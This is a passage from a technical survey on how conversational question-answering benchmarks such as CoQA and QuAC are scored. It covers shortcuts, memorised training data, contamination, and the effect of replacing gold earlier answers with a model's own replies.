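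A low score without the question or the passage doesn't rule out shortcuts either. On SQuAD, a network scored 79.1 F1 with both, 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage, and Kaushik and Lipton praise the dataset's design. But a model could still answer a "when" question by picking the only date in the passage. Neither baseline can detect this shortcut because it needs both inputs, even though it uses only one word of the question and one detail from the passage.

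Scores should also be compared with what a system would get by always giving the same answer. When Sen and Saffari deleted the questions from SQuAD 2.0's test items, BERT's F1 fell from 75.6 to 49.5. The remaining score need not reflect successful guessing, because about half of those questions have no answer and a system that always replied "no answer" would score about 50. On QuAC, BERT's F1 fell from 33.3 to 20.2, which is also about what a system would score by always replying "no answer".

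However, they had trained BERT with the questions. A model trained without the questions can learn to use whatever information is left, as Choi and colleagues' transition matrix did with the position of the previous answer.

### Finding a passage without the current question

In *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search*, Kim and Kim (2022) withheld the current question but kept the rest of the conversation. In conversational search, the system is not given the passage and has to find it in a large collection. Their main dataset, QReCC, has 54 million passages, and 78% of its questions come from QuAC.

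They measured success mainly by Recall@10, the percentage of questions for which the right passage is among the first ten results:

Recall@10 = 100 × (questions with the right passage in the top ten) ÷ (all questions).

A keyword search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the conversation, scored 65.1 with the current question and 58.4 without it. Searching with only the previous answer scored 46.4. Follow-up questions often contain few useful search terms. In one QReCC conversation about the James Bond film *A View to a Kill*, someone asks, "how old was the actor?" The earlier answers contain the names that lead to the right passage, Roger Moore and James Bond.

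Kim and Kim also trained a retriever made of two BERT networks. One turns the conversation into a vector, the other does the same for a passage, and the dot product of the two vectors measures how well they match. The retriever reached 59.1 with the current question, while a version trained and tested without that question reached 46.5, or 79% of that result.

They call this a retrieval shortcut because the history alone is enough to find the right passage. To see where it works, they separated questions that stay on the previous question's topic from questions that change the topic. The table gives Recall@10 for each kind. In the "rewritten question" row, a language model rewrites the question so that it stands alone, and the keyword search uses only the rewrite.

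| System | All questions | First question | Same topic | Topic switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, whole conversation | 65.1 | 56.1 | 90.8 | 36.3 |
| Keyword search, no current question | 58.4 | | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Keyword search, rewritten question | 50.5 | 56.1 | 65.7 | 52.8 |
| Trained retriever, whole conversation | 59.1 | 55.7 | 80.8 | 50.3 |
| Trained retriever, no current question | 46.5 | | 75.5 | 30.2 |
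| Trained retriever, hard wrong passages added | 76.1 | 70.9 | 88.1 | 63.0 |

When the topic stays the same, removing the current question lowers the keyword search's score by only 0.5 points and the trained retriever's by 5.3. When the topic changes, words from earlier in the conversation interfere with retrieval, and the keyword search scores much higher with a single rewritten question (52.8) than with the whole conversation (36.3).

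The split covers only 1,119 of the 8,209 test questions and includes none from QuAC. The keyword search's success also partly results from how the split was defined. Kim and Kim counted two questions as on the same topic if their correct passages shared enough keywords, so for those questions, words from the previous answer will tend to lead to the next passage.

Kim and Kim write that a trained retriever often ignores the current question. This is too strong for topic switches, where the ordinary retriever scored 20 points higher than the version without the question, so it must have been using it. They also point out that the ordinary retriever did worse than the rewriting system on first questions and topic switches, but the gaps are only 0.4 and 2.5 points respectively, or about one question in 267 and 14 in 573.

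The shortcut is even easier to exploit in the second dataset, OR-QuAC, where all the questions in a conversation have the same correct passage. A keyword search using only the conversation's first question ranked that passage in the top five 30.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% using only the current question.

### Training against hard wrong passages

Kim and Kim blame the shortcut on the wrong passages that the retriever sees in training. Training tries to make the loss small, where

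loss = −log(e^s⁺ ÷ (e^s⁺ + Σ e^s⁻)),

s⁺ is the retriever's score for the right passage, and each s⁻ is its score for a wrong one. The wrong passages are normally just the right passages for the other conversations in the same batch. With batches of 256, that gives 255 of them, most on unrelated subjects. If the conversation is about a Bond film, the history is enough to reject a passage about a football tournament.

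Suppose the right passage scores 10 and the 255 others score 0. The loss is then about 0.01, which leaves almost nothing to correct, even if the retriever ignores the current question. If we add a wrong passage about the same film and it also scores 10, the loss rises to 0.70. To reduce it, the retriever has to learn to tell the two passages apart, and often it can only do that by using the current question. Lai and colleagues gave the same explanation for shortcuts in reading comprehension.

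So the remedy is to add a hard wrong passage to each training example. Kim and Kim tried three ways of finding one. Passages from a search with a human-written standalone question raised Recall@10 from 59.1 to 71.6, and passages from a keyword search raised it to 73.5. The best passages came from a retriever trained in the ordinary way. Kim and Kim drew them from its top 100 results for each training conversation and used them to train a new retriever, which reached 76.1. Hiding parts of the history during training worked less well.

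The remedy raised scores by 15.2 points on first questions, 12.7 on topic switches and 7.3 on same-topic questions. Kim and Kim interpret this as a sign that the retriever depends less on the shortcut. But same-topic questions had less room to improve. The remedy eliminated 38% of the misses on same-topic questions, 34% on first questions and 26% on topic switches, so the retriever may just have become better at all three kinds of question. It would help to train a version that doesn't see the current question against hard passages, but Kim and Kim report no such result.

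Kim and Kim's own example of the shortcut is also ambiguous. In the Bond conversation, an answer about Moore's age is followed by a question about how many films he made in the role. The ordinary retriever's first result is a list of Moore's records that begins with his age, so the last answer does seem to have influenced it. Kim and Kim count this result as a failure because it isn't the passage in the answer key, but the list also mentions his "seven appearances as 007", which answers the question.

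### Answering from training memory

A language model may also be able to answer without the passage, because it has learned many facts from its training text. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. QuAC's passages come from Wikipedia, so a chat model could correctly answer a question about Gary Oldman's film roles without reading the passage. General knowledge doesn't help with the fur colour of Cotton, the kitten in a CoQA story, though a model might have memorised the story.

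The simplest check is to ask the question without the passage. In a conversation this takes two runs, one with the history and one without, because earlier answers may supply a name or date that helps the model recall the answer. A right answer in either run means the model didn't need the passage for that question. Like any partial-input baseline, this check doesn't show whether the model uses the passage when it has one.

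Another check is to edit the passage so that it contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues found that popular models relied too much on memorised information when the two conflicted. If we change *Batman Begins* to another title in the Oldman passage, a model should answer with the new title if it uses the passage and with *Batman Begins* if it relies on memory.

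A third check replaces real names with invented ones, so that the model has nothing to remember. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, compared this with editing. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory and wrote three one-sentence texts for each:

| Version | Text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| True | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
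| Edited | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
| Invented | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | What did the Zogloxians fight for? |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral all scored close to 100 F1 on the true and invented versions. On the edited version, GPT-3.5 fell below 70, and so did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. With the other prompt GPT-4 was practically unaffected, as were Llama 2 and Mixtral.

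Basmov and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's errors on the edited texts and found that the model had declined to answer in 93% of them and answered from memory in only 7%. A model that declines may have understood the sentence but not accepted what it stated. Failure on an edited passage is therefore weak evidence that a model can't read, though a correct answer is good evidence that the model used the text. This is why Basmov and colleagues prefer invented facts for measuring comprehension.

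Invented facts prevent a model from relying on memory, but it could still answer the question about the Zogloxians by copying whatever follows "fought for". To test whether models took in the whole sentence, Basmov and colleagues changed it to, for example, "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights." The text no longer states what they fought for, so the right response is to give no answer. Every model scored much lower on sentences with "might have" and on conditionals with "if". A manual check of ChatGPT's errors on texts that didn't answer the question found that it had treated the sentence as a plain statement in about 95% of them.

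When these harder sentences were about real facts, even models that had handled the plain edits went back to answering from memory. For example, given the text "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now", a model answered "Euro", which the text doesn't support. Telling models to ignore outside knowledge generally helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

These models are now two or more generations old, and Basmov and colleagues used single sentences instead of conversations. But the underlying problem remains. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that correct a source text when they should stay faithful to it.

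To use invented names in a conversation, we would have to replace the real names in the passage, the questions and the earlier answers together. If "Gary Oldman" remained in one earlier answer, the model could infer who the passage was about. Replacing the names would also leave the position cue intact, so this test has to be combined with others.

### Passages that drift from their training wording

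A model might also answer questions about a passage more accurately because the passage was in its training data. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested this with Wikipedia's edit histories. They took passages from six question answering datasets, none of them conversational, and collected other versions of them written by human editors. Then they scored how close each version was in meaning to the article in a model's training data, with 1 being the closest. This requires public training data, so they used eight small open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

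Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training text. In the steepest example Wu and colleagues give, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 71.1% when similarity was between 0.9 and 1.0 to 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Averaged over the models, the drop on BoolQ was more than 30%. Heavy editing might have made some passages worse, so they had people answer sample questions from four datasets. Human accuracy showed no consistent decline.

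A score of 12.5% on yes/no questions is far below chance, so ignorance can't explain it. The likely cause is that Wu and colleagues first asked each question without the passage and discarded those the model got right, to exclude answers from memory. OLMo-2-7B got 5.4% right this way on SQuAD 1.1, where lucky guesses are rare, and 48.7% on BoolQ, where they are common. The remaining BoolQ questions were ones the model had got wrong, so it would score zero if it repeated its answers after seeing the passage. The 12.5% therefore suggests that the model often repeated its first answer, or declined to answer, when the passage was unfamiliar. The figure may also rest on very few questions, since one right answer out of eight would give the same score.

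The decline on other datasets doesn't depend on this quirk of yes/no questions. It was steep on SQuAD 2.0 and much gentler on HotpotQA's multi-paragraph questions. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the decline. Since the filter had already excluded the questions that a model could answer unaided, familiar wording must help in some other way. Perhaps it prompts a memory that the question alone does not, or text close to the training data is easier for these models to process.

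### Have models seen CoQA and QuAC in training?

If familiar text is easier, it matters whether models have already seen the test passages, and they have almost certainly seen QuAC's. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words that also occur in the test examples and flagged more than 90% of QuAC, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The researchers inspected some of the matches by hand and found that in each one the training data contained the source text but not the questions and answers, so GPT-3 could have gained background knowledge but could not have memorised the replies. That knowledge doesn't seem to have helped much, since the paper names QuAC among the tasks on which GPT-3 lagged.

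Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* flagged 99% of QuAC examples as overlapping with the training data, based on matching runs of eight tokens. It estimates how much the overlap raised each model's score by subtracting the score on the unflagged examples from the score on all examples. The estimates for QuAC are 2.4 points for the 8B model, 11.0 for the 70B and 6.4 for the 405B.

These estimates are shaky. If 99% of the examples overlap with the training data, only 1% remain for comparison, or about 74 questions in a set the size of QuAC's development set. Meta's researchers also set the threshold for flagging an example separately for each dataset, choosing the one that gave the largest significant gain, which pushes the estimates up. The method also doesn't show whether the matching text came from the passages alone or also from the conversations.

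There is less evidence about CoQA. In *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) compiled 566 reports of whether test data had appeared in training data. They list both CoQA and QuAC for GPT-3, and CoQA for GLaM, a Google model. But any reported overlap above zero counts as contamination, and Sainz and colleagues warn that the evidence is hard to compare because the methods behind it differ so much.

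Unlike GPT-3, newer models may have seen the answers as well as the passages. CoQA and QuAC have been online since 2018, along with papers that quote from them, and companies have collected a great deal of web text since then. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for such text, found that for most of the contaminated entries in the benchmarks it checked, both the question and the answer appeared in the text. One cause was papers and blogs that cited a test item as an example. It gives no contamination figure for CoQA or QuAC, and there seems to be no published figure for either in the leading chat models of 2026.

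If the answers are in the training data, conversational tests are especially vulnerable to memorisation. By the tenth question of a CoQA conversation, a model given the gold history has seen the previous nine questions and answers word for word. A model that memorised the conversation could continue it and answer correctly without the passage. Replacing the names with invented ones would disrupt this recall, as would writing a new passage with new questions.

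## Replacing the correct earlier answers with the model's own

In ordinary use, a chatbot has only its own replies to a user's earlier questions, and some of them are wrong. Standard scoring instead gives the model the correct earlier answers, called the gold history, so it never has to answer a question with its own mistakes in the conversation.

A correct earlier answer helps keep the conversation on course, supplies a position cue and a candidate to exclude, and occasionally contains the next answer. Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Do not let the history haunt you*, discuss a CoQA conversation about a girl and her dog in the woods. The reference answer to "How about the dog?" is "acting very interested", and the reference answer to the next question, "How did he feel?", is "He was interested". SDNet incorrectly answered "little" to the first question. When the history contained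 the gold answer, SDNet answered the second question with "was acting very interested", which was already in the history. It answered "was thinking of turning back", which describes the girl, when the history contained its own "little" instead. Mandya and colleagues take this as a sign that correct earlier answers provide vital context, but in this example the earlier answer also answered the next question.

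### Gold history and predicted history

Let aₖ be the human-written answer to question qₖ, and âₖ the model's answer. With a gold history, the model M computes

âₖ = M(P, q₁, a₁, …, qₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, qₖ),

and with a predicted history it computes

âₖ = M(P, q₁, â₁, …, qₖ₋₁, âₖ₋₁, qₖ).

Both procedures use the same passage P and questions, and both score âₖ against aₖ by F1. With a predicted history, however, the model must answer the questions in order, because each answer becomes part of the next input.

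Suppose someone asks about the bakery passage, "Which sibling baked the bread?" and then "What did the other one do?" The right answers are "Mira" and "kept the accounts", but a model answers "Tom" to the first question.

| | Gold history | Predicted history |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first answer | Tom (F1 0) | Tom (F1 0) |
| First answer in the history | Mira | Tom |
| Model's second answer | kept the accounts (F1 100) | baked the bread (F1 0) |
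| Average F1 | 50 | 0 |

The model interpreted "the other one" correctly both times. If the last answer was Tom, the other one is Mira, and Mira baked the bread. The model loses 50 points because it followed the conversation, including its own mistake. A model that ignored the history and always named the second job in the sentence would get the second question right under both procedures. Replacing the correct earlier answers with the model's own can therefore lower the score of a model that uses the conversation without lowering the score of one that ignores it.

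### How far scores fall

When Mandya and colleagues ran SDNet on CoQA's development set, its F1 fell from 76.0 with the correct earlier answers in the history to 71.6 with the model's own. It fell for every kind of passage, by 3.3 points on Wikipedia articles and by as much as 5.2 on news.

Errors accumulated only slightly as conversations went on. In a further experiment on children's stories, the loss was 5.7 points in conversations of fewer than 12 questions and 6.8 in longer ones. SDNet used only the last two turns, which limits how far a mistake can spread. The loss depended much more on the length of the question than on the length of the conversation.

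| Length of question, in tokens | F1, gold history | F1, predicted history | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.4 | 38.2 | 25.2 |
| 3–4 | 59.9 | 50.3 | 9.6 |
| 5–6 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 6.1 |
| 7–9 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 or more | 60.2 | 60.4 | −0.2 |

The shortest questions depend most on the conversation, so a wrong history would mislead any reader. But a model that takes shortcuts would show the same pattern, as it would when the history is removed.

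The loss was larger on QuAC. Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci (2021), in *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering*, tested HAE and PosHAE, the two versions of BERT that mark earlier answers with embeddings. HAE's score fell from 63.4 to 53.5 and PosHAE's from 64.4 to 54.2. BERT with no history scores between 54 and 55, so the history no longer helped.

The losses on the two datasets aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and a QuAC model's own answers match the references less often. But the QuAC result fits the earlier evidence that QuAC models depend on where the last answer was. If the model marks the wrong sentence as its last answer, the position cue points to the wrong part of the passage.

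### Crossing off text that earlier answers have used

Siblini and colleagues had another explanation, which they call filtering. QuAC's answers seldom overlap, and after six turns they sometimes cover almost half of the passage. A model can therefore do better by avoiding text, rather than names, that earlier answers have used. Siblini and colleagues tested for this directly on QuAC.

They first checked how much a model's score would drop if it never reused words from earlier answers. Deleting every word used in the previous six answers from a perfect set of answers lowered its score only from 95.6 to 92.7. They then barred BERT without history from starting or ending an answer on a used word. Its score rose from 54.8 to 56.9, a gain of about a quarter of the 8.6 points that HAE gains from a gold history, and the rule required no understanding of the conversation. Forbidding used words in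 HAE's answers lowered its score slightly, from 63.4 to 62.5, perhaps because HAE had already learned to avoid most of them.

In the third experiment, they falsely marked the right answer to the current question as an earlier answer. HAE fell to 41.7 and PosHAE to 40.7, far below BERT without history. The passage and the question were unchanged, so the marks overrode their content, and both models were evidently steering away from marked text. Some of the fall could still be due to position, because a false mark also suggests that the conversation has reached that sentence, and a model that follows the position cue would move on to the next one.

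### Training on a mix of correct and predicted answers

Both groups tried to prepare models for their own mistakes by including some of those mistakes in the training histories. Mandya and colleagues first trained SDNet in the usual way, then continued training with histories in which each earlier answer was the correct one with probability ε = 0.5 and the model's own otherwise. On children's stories, this raised F1 with a predicted history from 54.1 to 59.1. The ordinary model scored 61.6 with a gold history, so the method recovered two thirds of the F1 lost by using predicted answers. For the other four kinds of passage, it recovered only about 20 to 40%.

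They also tried changing ε during training to move gradually from correct answers to predicted ones. This scored 58.2. However, their formula, ε = 1 − exp(−t/2N) for epoch t of N, rises over time, which would do the reverse. Unless the formula is a misprint, the experiment doesn't show whether a gradual move to predicted answers would have worked better than the coin toss.

Siblini and colleagues tried three versions of the idea on QuAC. The last column shows the results of the test in which the right answer was falsely marked as used.

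| Model and training | Gold history | Predicted history | Right answer marked as used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PosHAE, correct answers only | 64.4 | 54.2 | 40.7 |
| PosHAE, predicted answers only | 60.5 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| PosHAE, coin toss | 62.2 | 56.4 | 47.7 |
| PosHAE, gradual move to predicted answers | 62.4 | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| BERT with earlier questions, no answers | 58.3 | 58.3 | |

The gradual version recovered 3.9 of the 10.2 points lost. It also scored 2.0 points lower with a gold history, and false marks misled it much less. These results are expected if part of the original 64.4 came from ruling out the text of earlier answers, which works only when those answers are correct.

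The most surprising result is in the last row, where a model given the earlier questions but none of the answers did as well as the best of the others. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with MarCQAp, adding the earlier questions to correctly marked answers had barely helped. But when the answers are the model's own, only the questions in the history are certain to be accurate. Siblini and colleagues suggest combining the questions with this kind of training, but report no test of this.

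### People in conversation with four models

The noisy-history setting in *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* is a related test, but it also uses a fixed list of questions. In real use, the next question depends on the last reply. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) therefore had people talk to the models.

They chose 100 passages from QuAC's development set and four models, all built on BERT. The model they call BERT puts the previous two turns before the question. HAM learns which earlier turns are relevant, and the other two models are GraphFlow and ExCorD. For each model and passage, three crowd workers each held a conversation of 8 to 12 questions. The workers saw the article's title and background and QuAC's original first question, but not the passage. This produced 1,446 conversations and 15,059 question-answer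 pairs.

After each conversation, the worker read the passage and judged the answers. These first judgments were biased because workers took shortcuts. They tended to reject "cannot answer" without checking whether the passage held an answer, and to accept any date as the answer to a "when" question. Li and colleagues had two more people read the passage and check every answer, and used the majority verdict. Agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.598, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

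| | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, gold history | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| F1, predicted history | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Drop | 8.6 | 15.3 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Answers people judged correct | 82.6% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 87.9% |

The percentages in the last row are much higher than the F1 scores because a person can accept any correct answer to an open question. People also asked the models easier questions. About a third of their questions to BERT, HAM and ExCorD had no answer in the passage, compared with a fifth in QuAC. When a model gave a poor reply, people had little to follow up, so they resorted to asking "What else is interesting?", which the models nearly always answered acceptably.

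The models' ranking also changed. With a gold history, GraphFlow beat BERT, and ExCorD had a clear lead over HAM. People ranked GraphFlow last and found almost no difference between HAM and ExCorD. GraphFlow also came last with predicted history.

The evidence for the swap between BERT and GraphFlow is weaker than it looks. The gap in human judgments is 1.6 points on roughly 3,700 questions each, which is less than two standard errors even if we treat every question as independent. The swap also depends on the unanswerable questions. GraphFlow recognised only 72.5% of those in its human conversations, while the other three models recognised over 93%. On answerable questions alone, people judged 83.2% of GraphFlow's answers correct and 75.9% of BERT's.

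Gold history also misranks the four models on answerable questions, but in a different way. It puts GraphFlow first, at 66.6 F1, whereas people rank it third, behind HAM and ExCorD. Predicted history matches the human ranking. The ranking on answerable questions is better evidence against gold history than the overall ranking because it doesn't depend on how readily a model declines to answer.

### Questions that no longer fit the conversation

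The questions in a predicted-history test were written for a different conversation, so GraphFlow's 15.3 points may not measure only the share of its score that came from hints in the gold history. Li and colleagues examined 100 QuAC conversations with ExCorD's answers in the history and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid, in three ways.

In 44.0% of these cases, a word in the question no longer refers to anything. The reference answer to a question about the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb is "Punch in the Face", and the next question is "How did it fare?" ExCorD had replied that there was no answer, so "it" has nothing to refer to. In another 39.1%, the question doesn't follow from what came before. One example is whether Billy Graham retired after his mumps diagnosis, when the model's reply had not mentioned mumps. A person could still answer that from the passage,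 but the exchange is unlike anything in the model's training data.

The remaining 16.9% make sense but now have a different right answer. For example, when asked for other interesting aspects of a passage about a band, the human teacher mentioned one musician's return, while the model mentioned another's departure. The next question is "What happened following this change in crew?" If the model correctly says what followed the departure, the scorer marks it wrong.

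A question can become invalid even when the model's previous answer was right. Among the questions with a broken reference, 37.0% followed an open question that the model had answered correctly but differently from the reference answer. Only 39.8% followed a wrong answer. In most of the rest, the model had wrongly declined to answer or had given a shorter answer than the reference answer.

These questions could account for much of the 6.5 points that ExCorD lost over all questions. If the whole loss fell on the 23% that had become invalid, it would average 28 points on each, which is quite possible for questions that no longer make sense. The drop therefore combines at least three things: lost hints, real misunderstandings caused by earlier errors, and questions that nobody could fairly answer.

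### Repairing the questions

Li and colleagues tried to repair questions with broken references. They ran a coreference system, a program that works out which words refer to the same thing, on each question with the gold history and again with the predicted history. If a word such as "it" or "she" referred to different things in the two runs, they replaced it with the name from the gold history. For example, "How did it fare?" would become "How did Punch in the Face fare?" They counted two references as the same if their first mentions shared a word, so "elderly Chinese lady" matched "an elderly Chinese lady and a little boy".

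In a manual check, 72% of the questions that the program flagged as invalid were invalid, and it flagged 72% of all the invalid questions. It correctly rewrote 68% of the invalid questions it found, so it fixed about half of the total. In one failure, it turned "Did they arrest him for doing this?" into a question about arresting Phillip Harvey Spector "for doing pulled".

Rewriting barely changed the scores. ExCorD rose from 61.2 to 61.9 and HAM from 57.2 to 57.3, while BERT fell from 54.6 to 54.5 and GraphFlow from 49.6 to 48.2. These small changes don't prove that invalid questions did little harm, because broken references affect only about 10% of all questions (44% of 23%). If the program fixed half of those and raised the score on each by 28 points, the overall score would rise by only 1.4 points.

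Replacing the flagged questions with standalone versions written by people did no better, and ExCorD scored 61.7. These versions are often longer than any question in QuAC and can contain distracting details. In one example, the standalone version added "besides on 9 November 2009" to "Did he go on to any other notable matches?", and the model answered incorrectly.

Rewriting brought the automatic results somewhat closer to human judgments. Li and colleagues compared every pair of models on each passage and checked whether the automatic score and the human judges preferred the same one. Rewriting matched the judges' preference more often than the other methods for most pairs, and gold history matched it least often. But no method reached 70% agreement for any pair, and when GraphFlow was compared with HAM or ExCorD, predicted history without rewriting matched the judges more often than rewriting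 did.

The repair also can't help with questions that are incoherent or whose correct answer has changed. And it restores some of the hints that the gold history provided. If "What did the other one do?" becomes "What did Tom do?", the model no longer has to work out who "the other one" is.

### Who writes the earlier answers in current benchmarks

Many current multi-turn benchmarks for language models still supply the earlier answers. In *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), annotators held 110 conversations with a system that searches a document collection and answers from what it finds, and they corrected its replies on 92% of turns as they went. The benchmark then turns each question into a separate task that includes all the earlier questions and the corrected answers. Its successor, *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), picks one question from each of 666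 conversations and again supplies everything before it. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a competition based on the same setup, in which systems receive the history and write only the last reply.

A fixed history gives every model the same questions and ensures that they always make sense. The seminar report *Conversational Search* (2020) proposed scoring each turn this way to get this control, but acknowledged that such scores do little to measure whether a system can recover from its own mistakes.

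The earlier replies in a fixed history needn't be correct, or even come from people. In *MultiChallenge*, Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had one of six language models, chosen at random, write the assistant's side of each conversation, and people then edited the results. One of the benchmark's four categories, "self-coherence", tests whether a model stands by what it said earlier. But the model being tested usually didn't write the earlier replies, so if it contradicts one that it would never have given, the benchmark still counts it as contradicting itself.

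The effect of replacing correct earlier answers with the model's own depends on the task. For the main results in *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used each model's own earlier replies, then repeated the tests with GPT-4 replies that people had checked. On tasks where the model had to keep following an instruction from the first turn, Mixtral 8x7B scored 3.21 out of 10 with its own replies and 7.11 with the checked ones, while GPT-4's score rose only from 9.71 to 9.89. On separate tasks about a single document, which are closer to conversational question answering, Mixtral's score barely changed (7.42 to 7.47).

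Kwan and colleagues say the gaps arise because errors no longer carry over and because good replies serve as examples. The second effect probably matters for QuAC too. Several human-written answers in the history show a chat model how long a QuAC answer usually is, which should raise its F1 even if it reads the passage no better. *CoDi* (2024) tests language models on CoQA and QuAC with both human-written and predicted answers in the history, and describes using predicted answers as more realistic.

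Other benchmarks use a language model to simulate the user, so the questions can adapt to the replies. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models on requests that require software tools, with a simulated user who asks two follow-ups. All nine did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request. The best model resolved 69.6% of individual requests but completed only 39.8% of whole conversations. iKAT, a yearly evaluation of conversational search, added a simulated user alongside its fixed test in 2025 (*CFDA & CLIP at TREC iKAT 2025*, 2025). The 2026 edition varies the simulated user's patience and command of the language while keeping the information need the same (*RALI@iKAT 2026*, 2026).

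Simulated users solve the problem of invalid questions but introduce other problems. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, warn that such conversations can drift in uncontrolled ways and that models can favour other models from their own family. Simulated users may also be unconvincing. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, compared messages from real users of role-playing chatbots with imitations. When they only prompted a language model to imitate a user, a judge mistook its message for the human one 18% of the time. When they trained a separate model on each person's past conversations, this rose to 56%, slightly more than chance. A weak imitation could ask clearer or more patient questions than people do, which would make follow-ups easier to understand.

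Because scores depend on who wrote the earlier replies, *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the choice of history as part of the experiment and report it. It proposes comparing the full conversation with the user's messages alone and with the last message alone. Leaving out the earlier replies doesn't necessarily hurt chat models. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), keeping a model's own replies made the model less likely to succeed at the final turn.

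## Deleting and editing a chat model's earlier replies

A chat model's input includes its own earlier replies as well as the passage, so it can build on a claim it made three turns ago instead of going back to the passage.

Suppose a passage says that Mira baked the bread in the bakery she ran with Tom. After a flood, she reopened the shop in a former chapel, and Tom moved to York to teach. A user asks who baked the bread, and the model wrongly replies, "Tom did." The user then asks, "What did the baker do after the flood?" If the model builds on its own reply, it will say that the baker moved to York to teach. If we delete the reply and ask again, the question still makes sense, but the model can only learn who the baker was from the passage. If its answer changes from York to the chapel, the earlier reply probably caused the mistake.

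This kind of edit leaves the passage intact, unlike the masking tests on FlowQA and BERT, which blanked out words in the passage itself.

### What each edit isolates

Researchers have edited replies in several ways, and each comparison with the original conversation isolates something different.

| Change | What differs from the original conversation |
|---|---|
| Run the model again with nothing changed | Only chance variation between runs |
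| Delete the replies | Their content, the length of the input, and the positions of later text |
| Hide the replies but keep the position numbers of the remaining text | Content and length, but not positions |
| Replace each reply with "Noted." | Content and length, while user and model still alternate |
| Replace each reply with neutral text of the same length | Mainly content |
| Replace each reply with a wrong answer | Content, which now points to a known mistake |
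| Put all the user's messages into one | Both the replies and the division into turns |

The unchanged run is an important control because researchers often edit conversations that ended badly, and a second attempt at a failed task will sometimes succeed regardless of the edit.

The last comparison needs a single task that can be split. Four separate questions about a bakery have four answers, so combining them in one message creates a different task. Most of these studies therefore take one complete request and reveal it piece by piece.

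### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in May 2025) made this comparison on a large scale. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because 8 melt each hour, leaving 12. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds one fact per turn. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours" and must abandon that answer.

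Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including maths, programming and summarising, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with another language model playing the user. The models kept 95.1% of their score on the original request when it was split into pieces and sent as a list in one message. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces were sent over several turns.

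The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores with the 10th. The 90th percentile fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the two more than doubled.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" suggests four reasons why models do worse when instructions are spread over several turns: they answer too early, rely too much on their earlier wrong answers, give too much weight to the first and last turns, and write long replies that introduce assumptions. The main experiment can't show how much the earlier replies contributed, because every multi-turn conversation included them.

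It also provides little evidence about reading. Only the summarising task supplies documents, and these arrive in batches, so the model doesn't have all the evidence from the start. Laban and colleagues expect the largest losses on tasks where the model has to compose an answer and each new piece of information changes the whole solution. In CoQA and QuAC, each question has its own answer, which is usually short or copied from the passage. The 39% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much a chat model would lose on them.

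### Editing replies where there is usually no source text

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) generated new replies for 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1). GPT-5 then compared replies written with the full conversation history to replies written with less of it.

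Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the last exchange, often worked as well as or better than keeping the full history. Removing all the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it substantially.

The earlier replies in these main comparisons came from the original chatbots, not the tested models. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with each model's own replies, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS gave better answers without those replies, while Qwen and GPT-5.2 still did better with them. Omitting the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy on 103 maths problems split up as in Laban and colleagues' work.

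Huang and colleagues also looked for errors and habits that carried over from one reply to the next. In one conversation about a method for training neural networks, a model with the full history mostly answered the user's previous question again. A language model acting as judge found such carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%).

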